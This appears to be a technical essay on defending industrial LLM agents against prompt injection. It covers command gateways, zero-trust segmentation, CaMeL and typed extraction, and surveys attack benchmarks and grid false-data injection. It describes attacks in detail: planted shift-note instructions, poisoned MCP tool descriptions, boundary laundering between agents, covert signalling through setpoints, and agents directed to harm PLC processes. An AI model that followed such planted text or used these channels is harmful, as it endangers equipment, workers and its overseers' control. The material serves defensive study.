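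A developer might add string parameters to a plant's command set for harmless-looking tasks, such as loading a recipe by name, exporting a report to a named file or searching old readings with a typed query. Each string goes to a program that may give special meaning to a slash, a quotation mark or a leading dash. The agent can instead select the recipe by a number from 1 to 12, and the gateway can name the report file. If the agent needs free-form searches, they should run in a sandbox on a copy of the data, with no connection to the equipment.

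As with stored tank names, anyone who can edit recipe 7 can still change what "load recipe 7" does.

### What direct controller access allows

These checks are useless if the agent can reach the controllers without passing through the gateway. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how much harm LLM agents could do with such access. It connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes and gave models from five families a harmful goal for each process. The agents had a shell, Python, public software libraries for industrial protocols, and a network connection to the PLC. They were not told which protocol the PLC used or what each address controlled.

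In 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%), the agent brought the simulated process into the harmful condition and kept it there for the required time. At least one attempt succeeded for each combination of PLC and process.

In 98 of the failed attempts, the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but did not sustain the harmful condition. In the remaining five, it could read the PLC but never changed a relevant value. Agents had serious difficulty learning to communicate with the controller, but those that succeeded almost always changed a value that affected the process. A plant should not rely on this difficulty for protection, because an agent that helps with maintenance may already have the address list in its documents.

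After an agent had changed a relevant value, it reached the goal 44.2% of the time with limited information about the process and 64.0% of the time with more information. An honest agent needs much of the same information to be useful, so withholding it is an unattractive defence.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows what a misled agent could attempt if its computer had a shell and a network path to the PLC. The agents did not need a ready-made tool for writing to the controller, because they could build one from public software. However, the researchers told the agents to cause harm, so the experiment doesn't show how often planted text would make an agent with legitimate instructions attack a plant. They also simulated simplified processes and did not compare the results with agents behind a gateway.

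### Making the gateway the only route

In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and three government departments published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which covers most of the necessary separation. It applies "zero trust", an approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network and gives no machine access merely because of where it is. According to the guidance, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. On such a network, a PLC may accept commands from any computer that can send it a message, so removing the agent's password for the PLC achieves little if the agent can still reach it over the network.

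The first step is network segmentation, which divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them. The agent's computer should sit outside the control network, and a firewall should let it connect to the gateway but not to any PLC. The gateway has the only connection from the agent's side to the controllers. The agent can get readings from a copy of the plant data.

The second step is to separate the credentials:

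| Computer | What its credentials allow | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Submitting commands to the gateway and reading a copy of the plant data | PLC passwords, a shell, engineering software |
| Gateway | Writing to the listed tags | Email, a web browser, the model |
| Engineering workstation | Changing PLC programs and the gateway's list | Any connection from the agent |

CISA advises against connecting the login systems of the office and control networks, because intruders have used shared accounts to move from one to the other. If the agent's office account also works on the engineering workstation, an attacker who steers the agent might be able to log in there and change the gateway's list. The guidance strongly recommends that people who need remote access use a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and requires more than a password. The agent should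 not have an account on the jump host.

CISA also suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside the PLC. A PLC that supports them can reject a write to an alarm limit even when it comes from the gateway, which limits the damage from a bug in the gateway's table. Many older PLCs lack this feature.

The NSA followed on 8 October with its own sheet, *Hardening DoW Critical OT Environments With ZT Principles* (DoW is the US Department of War). It is mainly for owners and operators of national security and defence systems. It lists 84 activities, 26 of them high-impact steps that organisations can take now, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports the agency's warning that older equipment may not support the security controls common in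 offices. A small plant with old controllers may have to begin with the firewall and the separate accounts, which need no changes to the PLCs.

The agent's computer also needs to be free of general-purpose tools, including shells and vendors' engineering software. A shell lets an agent write its own client for the PLC, as the agents in PLCBench did. Intruders have misused engineering software against water systems, and CISA warns that such activity is hard to detect because it looks normal. A plant that wants an LLM to help write PLC code should run a separate agent on another computer and have an engineer review and load the code.

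The restriction applies to the agent, not the operators. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", and an operator should be able to stop a pump even when the gateway is down, using a separate screen and, for the most important equipment, a physical switch. If the gateway fails, it should forward nothing, so the PLC holds its last setpoint until a person changes it.

Segmentation can also weaken as firewall rules accumulate exceptions or a technician connects a laptop to two networks at once, so CISA advises checking the separation continuously. A fixed command set makes one such check fairly easy. A passive monitor on the control network can record every write to a PLC and compare it with the gateway's log and the operators' own actions. A write that matches neither means that a person or program has another route to the equipment.

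## Which injected instructions a fixed command set stops

If the command gateway is the only route to the equipment, a misled agent can affect the plant only by sending listed commands or by failing to send one. How much planted text can influence the agent's choice depends on what the agent has read before choosing. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to build agents and applies them to ten examples. Its guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Some plant tasks can be designed to follow this rule, but continuous control usually can't, because the agent has to read new input before each decision.

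### Choosing a command without reading anything else

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a trusted person's request into a predefined command and never receives the result. If an operator of the syrup tank says "warm it to 65", the model produces "set the temperature target to 65 °C", the gateway sends it, and the outcome appears on the operator's screen. An instruction planted in a maintenance note has no effect because the model never reads maintenance notes.

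An attacker can still influence the operator's request. If the operator pastes in a paragraph from a supplier's email, the model receives the supplier's words as part of a trusted instruction. An attacker can also deceive the operator into asking for the wrong thing.

The drawback is that the model does very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to an assistant that organises computer files, and find that it becomes immune to text planted in the files but loses most of the LLM's usefulness. At the syrup tank, the agent would amount to a voice-operated menu. That may still be useful, since deep menus were one reason for building the speech interface that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

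### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it uses any untrusted data. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry cannot add a second email, but it can change the text of the first.

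Suppose a supervisor asks the syrup tank's agent to heat batch 12 to the temperature on its recipe sheet and then stir it at 200 rpm. The agent plans to read the sheet, extract the temperature, set the target and start the mixer. A sentence planted in the sheet cannot add "open the outlet" to that plan, but it can make the extracted temperature 80 °C, which the gateway will accept because 80 is in range.

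Plans can also contain branches, such as "if the shift log mentions lumps, stir at 300 rpm, otherwise at 200". A false log entry about lumps would then make the agent stir at 300 rpm. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan told the agent to dismiss any cookie notice, so the agent clicked an advertisement disguised as one, which led to the attacker's website. Reviewers of a plan for the tank should therefore check whether each branch would be safe if it were taken because of false information.

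If a plan fixes the commands but not their parameters, injected instructions can still influence what the commands act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only "find" and "move". Injected instructions could make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers presented in 2025, turns the plan into a complete program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

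1. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

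CaMeL's labels can record where a value came from, but a fixed command set does not. The gateway receives the same command, "Set the temperature to 80 °C", whether the 80 came from the recipe database or from an email. With CaMeL, the plant could write a policy that accepts the value from the database and refuses the one from the email. The policy would not help if somebody had entered a wrong temperature in the recipe database.

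### Reading first and then choosing

An agent that looks after the tank overnight reads the level, the alarms and the shift notes, sends a command, and then reads them again. Any planted sentence is already in the text the model is using when it chooses a command, as it was in the WinCC demonstration. The attacker may be able to change the command, its value, its timing, or whether the agent acts at all.

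Nobody can predict how much of this a given sentence will achieve, so the safest assumption is that the attacker controls everything the model writes. The command set then gives the following guarantee. Let R be the set of command sequences that would pass every check, starting from the plant's present condition, and let h(s) be the damage that a sequence s would do. The gateway forwards only commands that pass, so whatever the model writes, the sequence that reaches the equipment belongs to R. Therefore:

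damage ≤ the largest h(s) for any s in R

An attacker can do no more harm through the agent than the worst sequence of commands the checks permit. This limit doesn't depend on the model, so switching to one more susceptible to injected instructions makes the worst outcome more likely but no more severe. The same limit applies to harm from the model's own mistakes.

The argument depends on four conditions:

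- The agent has no other route to the equipment.
- The checks do not rely on information that the model supplies or the attacker can alter.
- Each command does only what its entry in the list describes.
- No person or program acts on the agent's prose.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If an operator opens a valve by hand on the agent's advice, that action is outside R. The limit also does little if the command list is too broad. If the list includes a command such as "write any value to any tag", R contains almost everything the control system can do.

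### The worst sequence at the syrup tank

Suppose an attacker has full control of the syrup tank's agent, and the gateway accepts the original list of 35 messages in any order.

| What the planted text asks for | What the command set does |
|---|---|
| Change an alarm limit or reset the mixer's motor | Stops it, because the list has no such command |
| Heat the syrup to 95 °C | Stops it, because the value is out of range |
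| Run a script | Stops it, because the gateway rejects anything outside the grammar |
| Pass a written instruction to another agent | Stops it on this channel, because no command has a text field |
| Open both valves | Lets it through, and fresh ingredients run towards the packing line |
| Open the outlet before the batch is ready | Lets it through, although the same command is correct an hour later |
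| Hold while the tank is filling | Lets it through, and the level keeps rising until something else stops it |
| Signal a secret by varying the temperature | Lets it through, but slowly |

Other harmful sequences contain only ordinary commands. The attacker could set the temperature to 80 °C and stop the mixer, which would let sugar settle and burn on the heated wall. Switching the mixer between 0 and 400 rpm all night would wear out the motor, even though both speeds are within the allowed range.

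Giving each operating mode its own list makes R smaller, but perhaps less than the designer expects. The filling list has commands for the inlet and the draining list has commands for the outlet, so no single list lets the agent open both. But a misled agent could open the inlet during filling, leave it open, and then open the outlet once the batch record moves on to draining. The draining list has no command to close the inlet. A reviewer who checked each list separately would miss this sequence. The PLC could prevent it by closing the inlet whenever filling ends.

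### Harm by doing nothing

A command set cannot prevent an agent from staying idle. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a booking assistant, an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar event for the model not to perform any actions. The equivalent at the tank might be a shift note with an instruction to ignore high readings until morning because a level sensor is under test. Removing "hold" from the list would not help, because a misled agent could still send no command at all.

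Attacks can disrupt work even when they miss their main goal. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test suite for office agents, measured how often agents completed the user's task under attack. Most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points. *AgentDojo* treats the completion rate under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service (making a system unavailable).

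The plant therefore has to remain safe if the agent never sends another command. An engineer can test this by disconnecting the agent at the worst moment of a batch. If a tank overflows, its level protection depended on the agent, and changing the list of allowed commands will not fix that.

### Leaking information through permitted commands

A misled agent can send information out by choosing between harmless commands. Three messages from a list of 35 allow 35³ = 42,875 sequences, more than enough to encode a four-digit door code. Choosing between 60 and 65 °C every ten minutes would be less conspicuous. Each choice conveys one bit, so the 14 bits needed for the same code would take about two hours and twenty minutes.

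This works only if the agent knows the code and an outsider can see the settings, perhaps through a supplier's access to plant data. Keeping passwords and door codes out of the agent's reach is easier than closing the channel. Rejected commands can leak information too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses the criticism that CaMeL originally retried failed programs, which could let an observer learn something from the pattern of failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues also doubt that the older remedy of listing such channels and narrowing each one will be enough as agents become more strategic.

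At the tank, this leakage is probably a smaller concern than a spoiled batch, but it would matter more for an agent that reads trade secrets or security plans.

### Spread from one agent to another

Planted text can also pass between agents, even when each agent is well protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. A coordinating agent received the request, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside address.

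The instruction had no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, which had fixed their plans before seeing the data. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted sentence, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to the next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

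The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the data.

A fixed command set between agents achieves a similar separation more bluntly. If the syrup tank's agent can send a scheduling agent only "code 4, tank 1", it cannot pass on a planted sentence. The code can still be false, and a scheduler that responds to code 4 by sending the next batch to another tank could then overfill that tank. When several agents exchange codes, the reviewer has to include in R whatever each recipient does in response.

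### AgentDojo's tool filter

In 2024, AgentDojo provided an early test of restricting an agent's actions. It contained 97 tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and 629 test cases that each paired a task with an attack. In one defence, the tool filter, the model selected the tools it needed for a task before reading any data, and the system disabled the rest. An agent asked to "summarise my emails" could then read email but not send it.

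The filter reduced the attacks' success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7.5%. Similar attacks on the same model without a defence succeeded nearly half the time. The filter worked mainly because many of the tasks only required reading information, while the attacker needed to write or send something.

In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. "Start pump 2" could likewise serve both the task and an attack. The share may well be higher for plant agents that are authorized to act, because their useful commands are the ones that move equipment. The filter's success is therefore weak evidence that a fixed command set will stop injected instructions when every command in it writes to a PLC.

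Debenedetti and colleagues also foresaw an attack that the original tests did not cover. If an agent handles several tasks without clearing its context, planted text can instruct it to wait for a task that unlocks the right tools. An agent with separate lists for each mode has the same weakness. A sentence it reads during filling could take effect hours later, when the outlet becomes available. Clearing the model's context at each change of mode would make this harder.

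The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones resist the same attacks much better. The 17% figure is still informative because it is a property of the tasks and tools rather than the model.

### Tests of CaMeL in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They also measured how many harmless tasks the agents completed in the office setting and in AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. One AssetOpsBench task was to identify which of a chiller's sensors could indicate an overheating compressor. The table shows results without any such defence and with ordinary CaMeL on each agent.

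| Model | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL | Office tasks completed, without and with | Maintenance tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0% | 91.1%, 84.4% (excluding refusals) | 88.4%, 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2% | 87.5%, 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5% | 78.4%, 38.1% | 81.2%, 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% | 75.9%, 55.4% |
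| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0.0% | 27.8%, 13.4% | 64.3%, 20.5% |

CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results show only CaMeL's drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this resistance may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They ran CaMeL without policies on data, so the figures measure only the protection from fixing the plan.

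Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. Less often, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a nearby one, and the plan continued with the wrong data. This failure would be serious in a plant. If a plan for the syrup tank uses sensor readings, ordinary code should check each reading's tag and time first.

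The researchers ran the attacks only on the office tasks. The maintenance results show that an industrial agent can do much of its work with a plan fixed in advance, but that work was finding and interpreting information and did not involve moving any equipment.

CaMeL does much worse when tasks need constant replanning. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to change its plan and follow a legitimate instruction it finds along the way, such as a notice to log in first. CaMeL blocked all the attacks with each of four main models, but it also completed none of the tasks. The tool filter also reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed, from 53% to 8%.

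Li and colleagues chose tasks that an advance plan cannot handle, so a score near zero is unsurprising. Their benchmark does not show how common such tasks are in practice. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks needed replanning, which explains why earlier results looked so good.

Foerster and colleagues had computer-use agents plan ahead, although such agents normally look at the screen before every click. The model wrote long plans with fallbacks for whatever might appear. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of their steps were alternatives that a given run never used. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen freely.

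CaMeL can also miss attacks tailored to the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) took 40 AgentDojo cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted the planted instruction without any added defence, and rewrote the attacks to depend on a condition, stay on the user's topic, and alter the content of an action the user had requested instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 then succeeded. With CaMeL only one did, but the agent completed just 11 of the user's tasks.

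A fixed command set has the same difficulty with an attack that alters a requested action, because a legitimate command with the wrong temperature looks like one with the right temperature. The numbers are small, and the gap between one success and seven could shrink or grow in a larger test. In the same experiment, PromptArmor, a filter that uses an LLM to detect and remove planted instructions, let three attacks through while the agent completed 36 tasks. That result might suit an office assistant better, but defences that try to recognise malicious text tend to fail once attackers adapt, and Foerster and colleagues describe such defences for computer-using agents as fragile. Chang and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to each defence, so PromptArmor's result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

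*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cautions against directly comparing defences that act at different points in a system. The same caution applies to using these results to predict what would happen in a plant, because CaMeL limits how untrusted data can influence an agent, while a fixed command set limits what the agent can send. None of these experiments attacked an agent that controlled physical equipment.

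### When the restriction is enough

For some tasks, a fixed command set is enough to prevent harmful commands, even if the agent reads anything an attacker sends it. Suppose an agent manages the temperature of a tank of finished syrup. It can only set the temperature to 55, 60 or 65 °C, hold, or escalate with one of eight codes. Engineers have established that the syrup keeps at all three temperatures, that switching between them does no harm, and that the tank is safe if the agent stops responding. An attacker with complete control of the agent could still waste steam and call the operator repeatedly.

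A fixed command set limits the damage an injected instruction can do, and that limit stays the same when the supplier updates the model or someone invents a new kind of injection. The plant's owner can therefore largely ignore how often attacks succeed. Engineers can establish the limit with the methods they already use for valves and heaters, without understanding the model. The restriction also barely reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, because the job needs only the twelve messages in the set. The main remaining weakness is that repeated false calls may lead the operator to ignore a real one.

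A sceptic can reply that a simple rule in the PLC could choose between three temperatures without a language model. An LLM is useful because it can read an unfamiliar alarm, a procedure and last week's maintenance notes, and then decide what to do, often choosing from many commands. Fault recovery, which Vyas and colleagues propose for such agents, is a clear example. On this view, the restriction is sufficient only where the agent adds little.

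The objection is persuasive for fault recovery but less so for routine work. Since the PLC keeps the temperature steady, the agent can translate requests or write a plan that branches on measured numbers. Foerster and colleagues' results suggest that plans with enough fallbacks can handle much of the work that seems to require constant observation. A batch process is also probably more predictable than a computer screen, since engineers wrote its sequence.

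A plan that didn't account for foam would still fail if the syrup foamed. The agent would then have to escalate, or read the notes and choose what to do itself. If it chooses itself, the command list limits the damage, but the permitted commands can still ruin a batch and put ingredients in the packing line. Reducing the risk further requires keeping planted text away from the model or refusing permitted commands when the tank is in the wrong condition for them.

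## Removing free text from what the agent reads

A planted sentence can steer the agent only if it reaches the model. To keep such sentences out, engineers first have to find out what text the model receives, which is often more than the agent's designers expect. Along with levels, temperatures and alarms, the syrup tank's agent receives a tag name for each reading, a description of each alarm and a paragraph on how to use each tool.

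### Listing every string

An engineer can make the inventory in six steps:

1. Record everything the program sends to the model during ordinary work, in every operating mode and during faults such as a lost sensor. Design documents are a poor substitute because software libraries often add text of their own.
2. Review the parts that the plant's own engineers wrote and that never change, such as the standing instructions, and set them aside.
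3. Trace every other string to the database, file or device that supplied it.
4. Write down who can change it there, directly or indirectly. A supplier has no account on the maintenance system, but a technician might paste the supplier's email into a work order.
5. Decide what the agent needs the string for, and replace it with the least that meets the need. That could be nothing, a code, an entry from a trusted table or a few typed fields.
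6. Put a different nonsense word in each source, run a test copy of the agent and search the new recording. Any word that turns up came through a path that the engineer missed.

For the syrup tank, the result might look like this:

| Text | Who can write it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm descriptions | Engineers, and suppliers whose alarm lists the plant imported | An alarm number, with a sentence from a trusted table |
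| Tag names | Engineers and outside integrators | A fixed number, with a name from a trusted table |
| Operator logs | Every operator, sometimes contractors | Reason codes |
| Work orders | Planners, contractors, anyone who can report a fault | Equipment number, job code and dates |
| Manuals and data sheets | The manufacturer, and anyone who handled the file | Numbered steps that an engineer has approved, or typed fields |
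| Emails | Anyone | Nothing |
| Tool names and descriptions | The developers of the connected software | The plant's own descriptions |
| Tool results and error messages | The connected software and the devices behind it | Typed values and codes from a fixed list |
| Text in numeric registers | The device's vendor, and anyone who can write to the device | Nothing |
| The agent's notes from earlier tasks | Anyone whose text the agent read at the time | The gateway's log of commands |

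A trusted table maps each alarm number to a description that an engineer wrote and reviewed. When alarm 117 occurs, a program outside the model looks up the number and inserts "Tank level high", so the model never receives the description in the alarm system. The table needs the same change control as the command set.

Numeric registers can carry text because a 16-bit Modbus register can hold two characters, and a device can spread a message over consecutive registers. If a tool converts those registers to text, or the model recognises the character codes, the model can read the message. A range check prevents this for most measurements. Two printable characters make a number between 8,224 and 32,382, whereas a temperature in tenths of a degree stays below 1,000 in a tank that never reaches 100 °C. The program should therefore pass on only listed registers and reject values outside each register's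 range.

If an outside provider hosts the model, the connection to it also belongs in the inventory. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attacker intercepting the traffic between a robot and its model and altering the sensor data. Encrypting and authenticating the connection helps against this attack, but replacing text with codes does not.

Removing free text also removes information the agent should have. For example, a technician might have added "gasket leaking, do not drain" to an alarm description. If such remarks are common, the plant can give operators an "outlet out of service" code to set, which the gateway can also check. The remaining free text can stay on the operators' screens. An owner who wants an LLM's help with it can run a separate advisory agent that reads everything but cannot issue commands.

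### Extraction by an isolated model

Some documents contain values that the agent needs, such as the temperature on a recipe sheet. As in CaMeL, a second model with no tools can extract these values without passing the rest of the text to the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the dual LLM pattern, and the second model the quarantined model.

In both designs, the model that plans the actions never sees the extracted value. This works when the plan is fixed in advance, but not when the agent needs the value to decide what to do. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes showing the agent values that belong to listed data types, while still blocking free-form text.

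At the syrup tank, the extraction could work like this:

1. A program starts the extraction model with an empty context and gives it one recipe sheet and a list of fields. Because each document gets a fresh start, text in one cannot affect how the model reads another.
2. The model returns a temperature (one of the 13 that the tank accepts, or "not found"), a mixer speed (one of nine, or "not found"), and a yes or no for whether the sheet contains instructions aimed at an AI system.
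3. The program parses the reply as strictly as the gateway parses a command. If anything is wrong with the reply, the program passes on "not found" for both values, and never the reply itself or an error message that quotes it.
4. The agent receives the three results and nothing else from the sheet.

"Not found" is necessary for the same reason as "hold" in the command set. Without it, a model that can't find the temperature has to make one up.

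There are 14 × 10 × 2 = 280 possible results, and none can contain an instruction to open the outlet. An attacker with complete control of the extraction model can only choose among these results, and an engineer can work out what the agent might do with each.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses the dual LLM pattern and similarly finds that an injected instruction can corrupt the quarantined model's answer but cannot add a tool call. In one example, an injected instruction makes the quarantined model quote the user's notes in a draft email reply, which the plan then sends. Typed fields leave much less room for such leaks, but the answer can still be wrong.

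### False values in valid fields

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* gives some idea of how often extracted values might be wrong. Adriana Watson, Marco Bücheler and Grant Richards of Purdue University gave five models six industrial tasks, such as writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, or extracting prices from vendors' offers. Each model had to return its answer in a prescribed structure, so its job resembled the extraction model's. The researchers planted instructions in the source document or at the end of the prompt. These instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%).

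Success rates depended heavily on the attacker's aim. Instructions to override the task, leak information or break the structure succeeded in 30 to 46% of GPT-4o's trials and at most 2% of Claude Sonnet's. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded in 100% of GPT-4o's trials and 45% of Claude Sonnet's. Attacks on three small open models succeeded more often overall, at average rates of 84 to 90%. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works so well because it looks like normal use. Legitimate documents also contain corrections, and a model that applies one isn't visibly disobeying instructions.

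Attacks at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for attacks inside documents. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to a plant whose own program writes the prompt, because an outsider could then reach the model only through the document.

These percentages are rough. The models generated the synthetic documents from templates, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The design as described implies 4,500 attack trials, but the paper reports 3,000 without explaining the difference. It lists "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" among the models tested but gives results for "Claude Sonnet 5", so it is unclear which version the 45% belongs to. The researchers scored attacks by searching the output for telltale text, so they may have counted some warnings that quoted the planted value as successful attacks.

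The researchers supplied the required structure only in the prompt, and no outside program enforced it. A strict parser would have rejected most of the answers that broke the structure, but it would have accepted the false values, because $0.01 is a valid price. Typed extraction keeps a document's instructions from reaching the agent, but it doesn't check whether the extracted values are true.

Checking that the extracted number appears in the document would catch a value the model invented, but not one an attacker planted, since the attacker's text usually contains the number. Watson and colleagues recommend cross-checking against other sources. At the syrup tank, a program could compare the sheet's temperature with the one in the recipe database and escalate if they differ. But if the database already holds the temperature, the agent may not need the sheet.

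The study also shows the risk of leaving one text field in an otherwise typed answer. In one trial, Claude used a text field for compliance flags to warn that a vendor's offer contained an instruction to change the price, and it reported the correct price. In another, it noticed an attempt to leak a confidential reference number but repeated the number in its warning. A yes-or-no field would have warned of the attempt without revealing the number.

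### Tool descriptions and connected servers

Tool descriptions are easy to leave out of the inventory because they look like part of the software. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the WinCC demonstration used, programs called servers provide the tools. The application copies the names and descriptions of the available tools into the system prompt (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*). Whoever publishes a server can therefore put text in the system prompt alongside the developers' own instructions.

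Zhang and colleagues built 2,000 attack cases with 405 tools, and the highest success rate they observed was 75.83%. Some attacks used a tool whose name closely resembled that of a trusted one. In others, the tool returned a false error message with an instruction that the agent supposedly had to follow to get its result. A plant agent that receives raw error messages from its tools would be exposed to these false errors, even if an engineer had reviewed every tool description.

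Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested poisoned tool descriptions in 32 cases on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time when the poisoned tool was new to the agent, and 95.2% when the attacker had altered the description of a tool already in use. A filter for malicious prompts reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. The descriptions presented the harmful step as a requirement of the tool, which left little for the filter to detect. The exact percentages deserve some caution because several, such as 99.8%, don't match any whole number of successes in the 160 runs per model.

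A plant can protect its tool descriptions fairly easily, because an agent behind a command gateway needs only a few tools. The plant's engineers can write the descriptions themselves, and a program can compare them with the approved copies each time the agent starts. If a supplier's update changes a word, the agent stays off until somebody reviews the change.

The number of connected servers may matter too. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, gave agents between one and five servers, one of which the attacker controlled:

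| Servers connected | Successful attacks | Attacks that spread to another server's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The trend is plausible, because all the servers' output ends up in one context and each additional server gives a misled agent more tools to misuse. But the evidence for these numbers is weak. Maloyan and Namiot don't report the number of trials behind each row or any margin of error. The figure for one server is the same as their overall rate for instructions planted in MCP data, so it may come from a different set of tests than the other rows. The servers handled files, code, databases and chat messages. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) are old.

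The same paper measured how separating servers affects attack success and task completion. With no barrier between servers, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time, and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. A complete ban on passing data between servers cut attack success to 8.7%, but also cut task completion to 61.8%. Requiring the user's consent for each transfer resulted in 31.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion, though this result assumes that users read the requests carefully.

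The syrup tank's agent doesn't need to combine several servers, as an office assistant might. It can use one server that the plant's engineers have reviewed, with no access to email or a calendar. The engineers should also disable MCP's "sampling" feature, which lets a server send text to the model as though the user had written it. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks through this feature succeeded 67.2% of the time.

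### False readings that agree with each other

An agent that reads no free text still reads numbers. A temperature reading cannot contain an instruction, but a false one can lead an agent that is working as intended to make a harmful decision. For example, if the thermometer in a syrup tank shows 45 °C when the syrup is at 65 °C, the agent could reasonably decide to heat it.

False readings give an attacker less freedom than text does. The attacker must know how the agent responds to each reading and have access to a sensor or its connection, while anyone can send an email. False readings would also mislead an operator or a PLC, so the problem is much older than LLM agents. The best-known analysis of it is about power grids.

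A grid's control centre receives more readings than it strictly needs, and they have to fit together. State estimation uses this redundancy to find the most likely condition of the grid and to detect bad readings. Let z be the list of readings, x the unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e the measurement errors. In a simplified linear model, a matrix H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, links them:

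z = Hx + e

The control centre calculates the state that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If its size exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get around this test. Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be wrong by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

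x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

The new residual is:

r′ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too, and a stricter threshold would not separate the two.

Suppose two lines bring 30 and 20 megawatts (MW) into a substation, and a third meter measures the total of 50. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 35, the numbers no longer add up. With equally accurate meters, the best fit is 33.3, 18.3 and a total of 51.7, which differs from each reading by about 1.7 MW. If the attacker also raises the total to 55, the readings of 35, 20 and 55 agree perfectly, and the control centre overestimates the incoming power by 5 MW.

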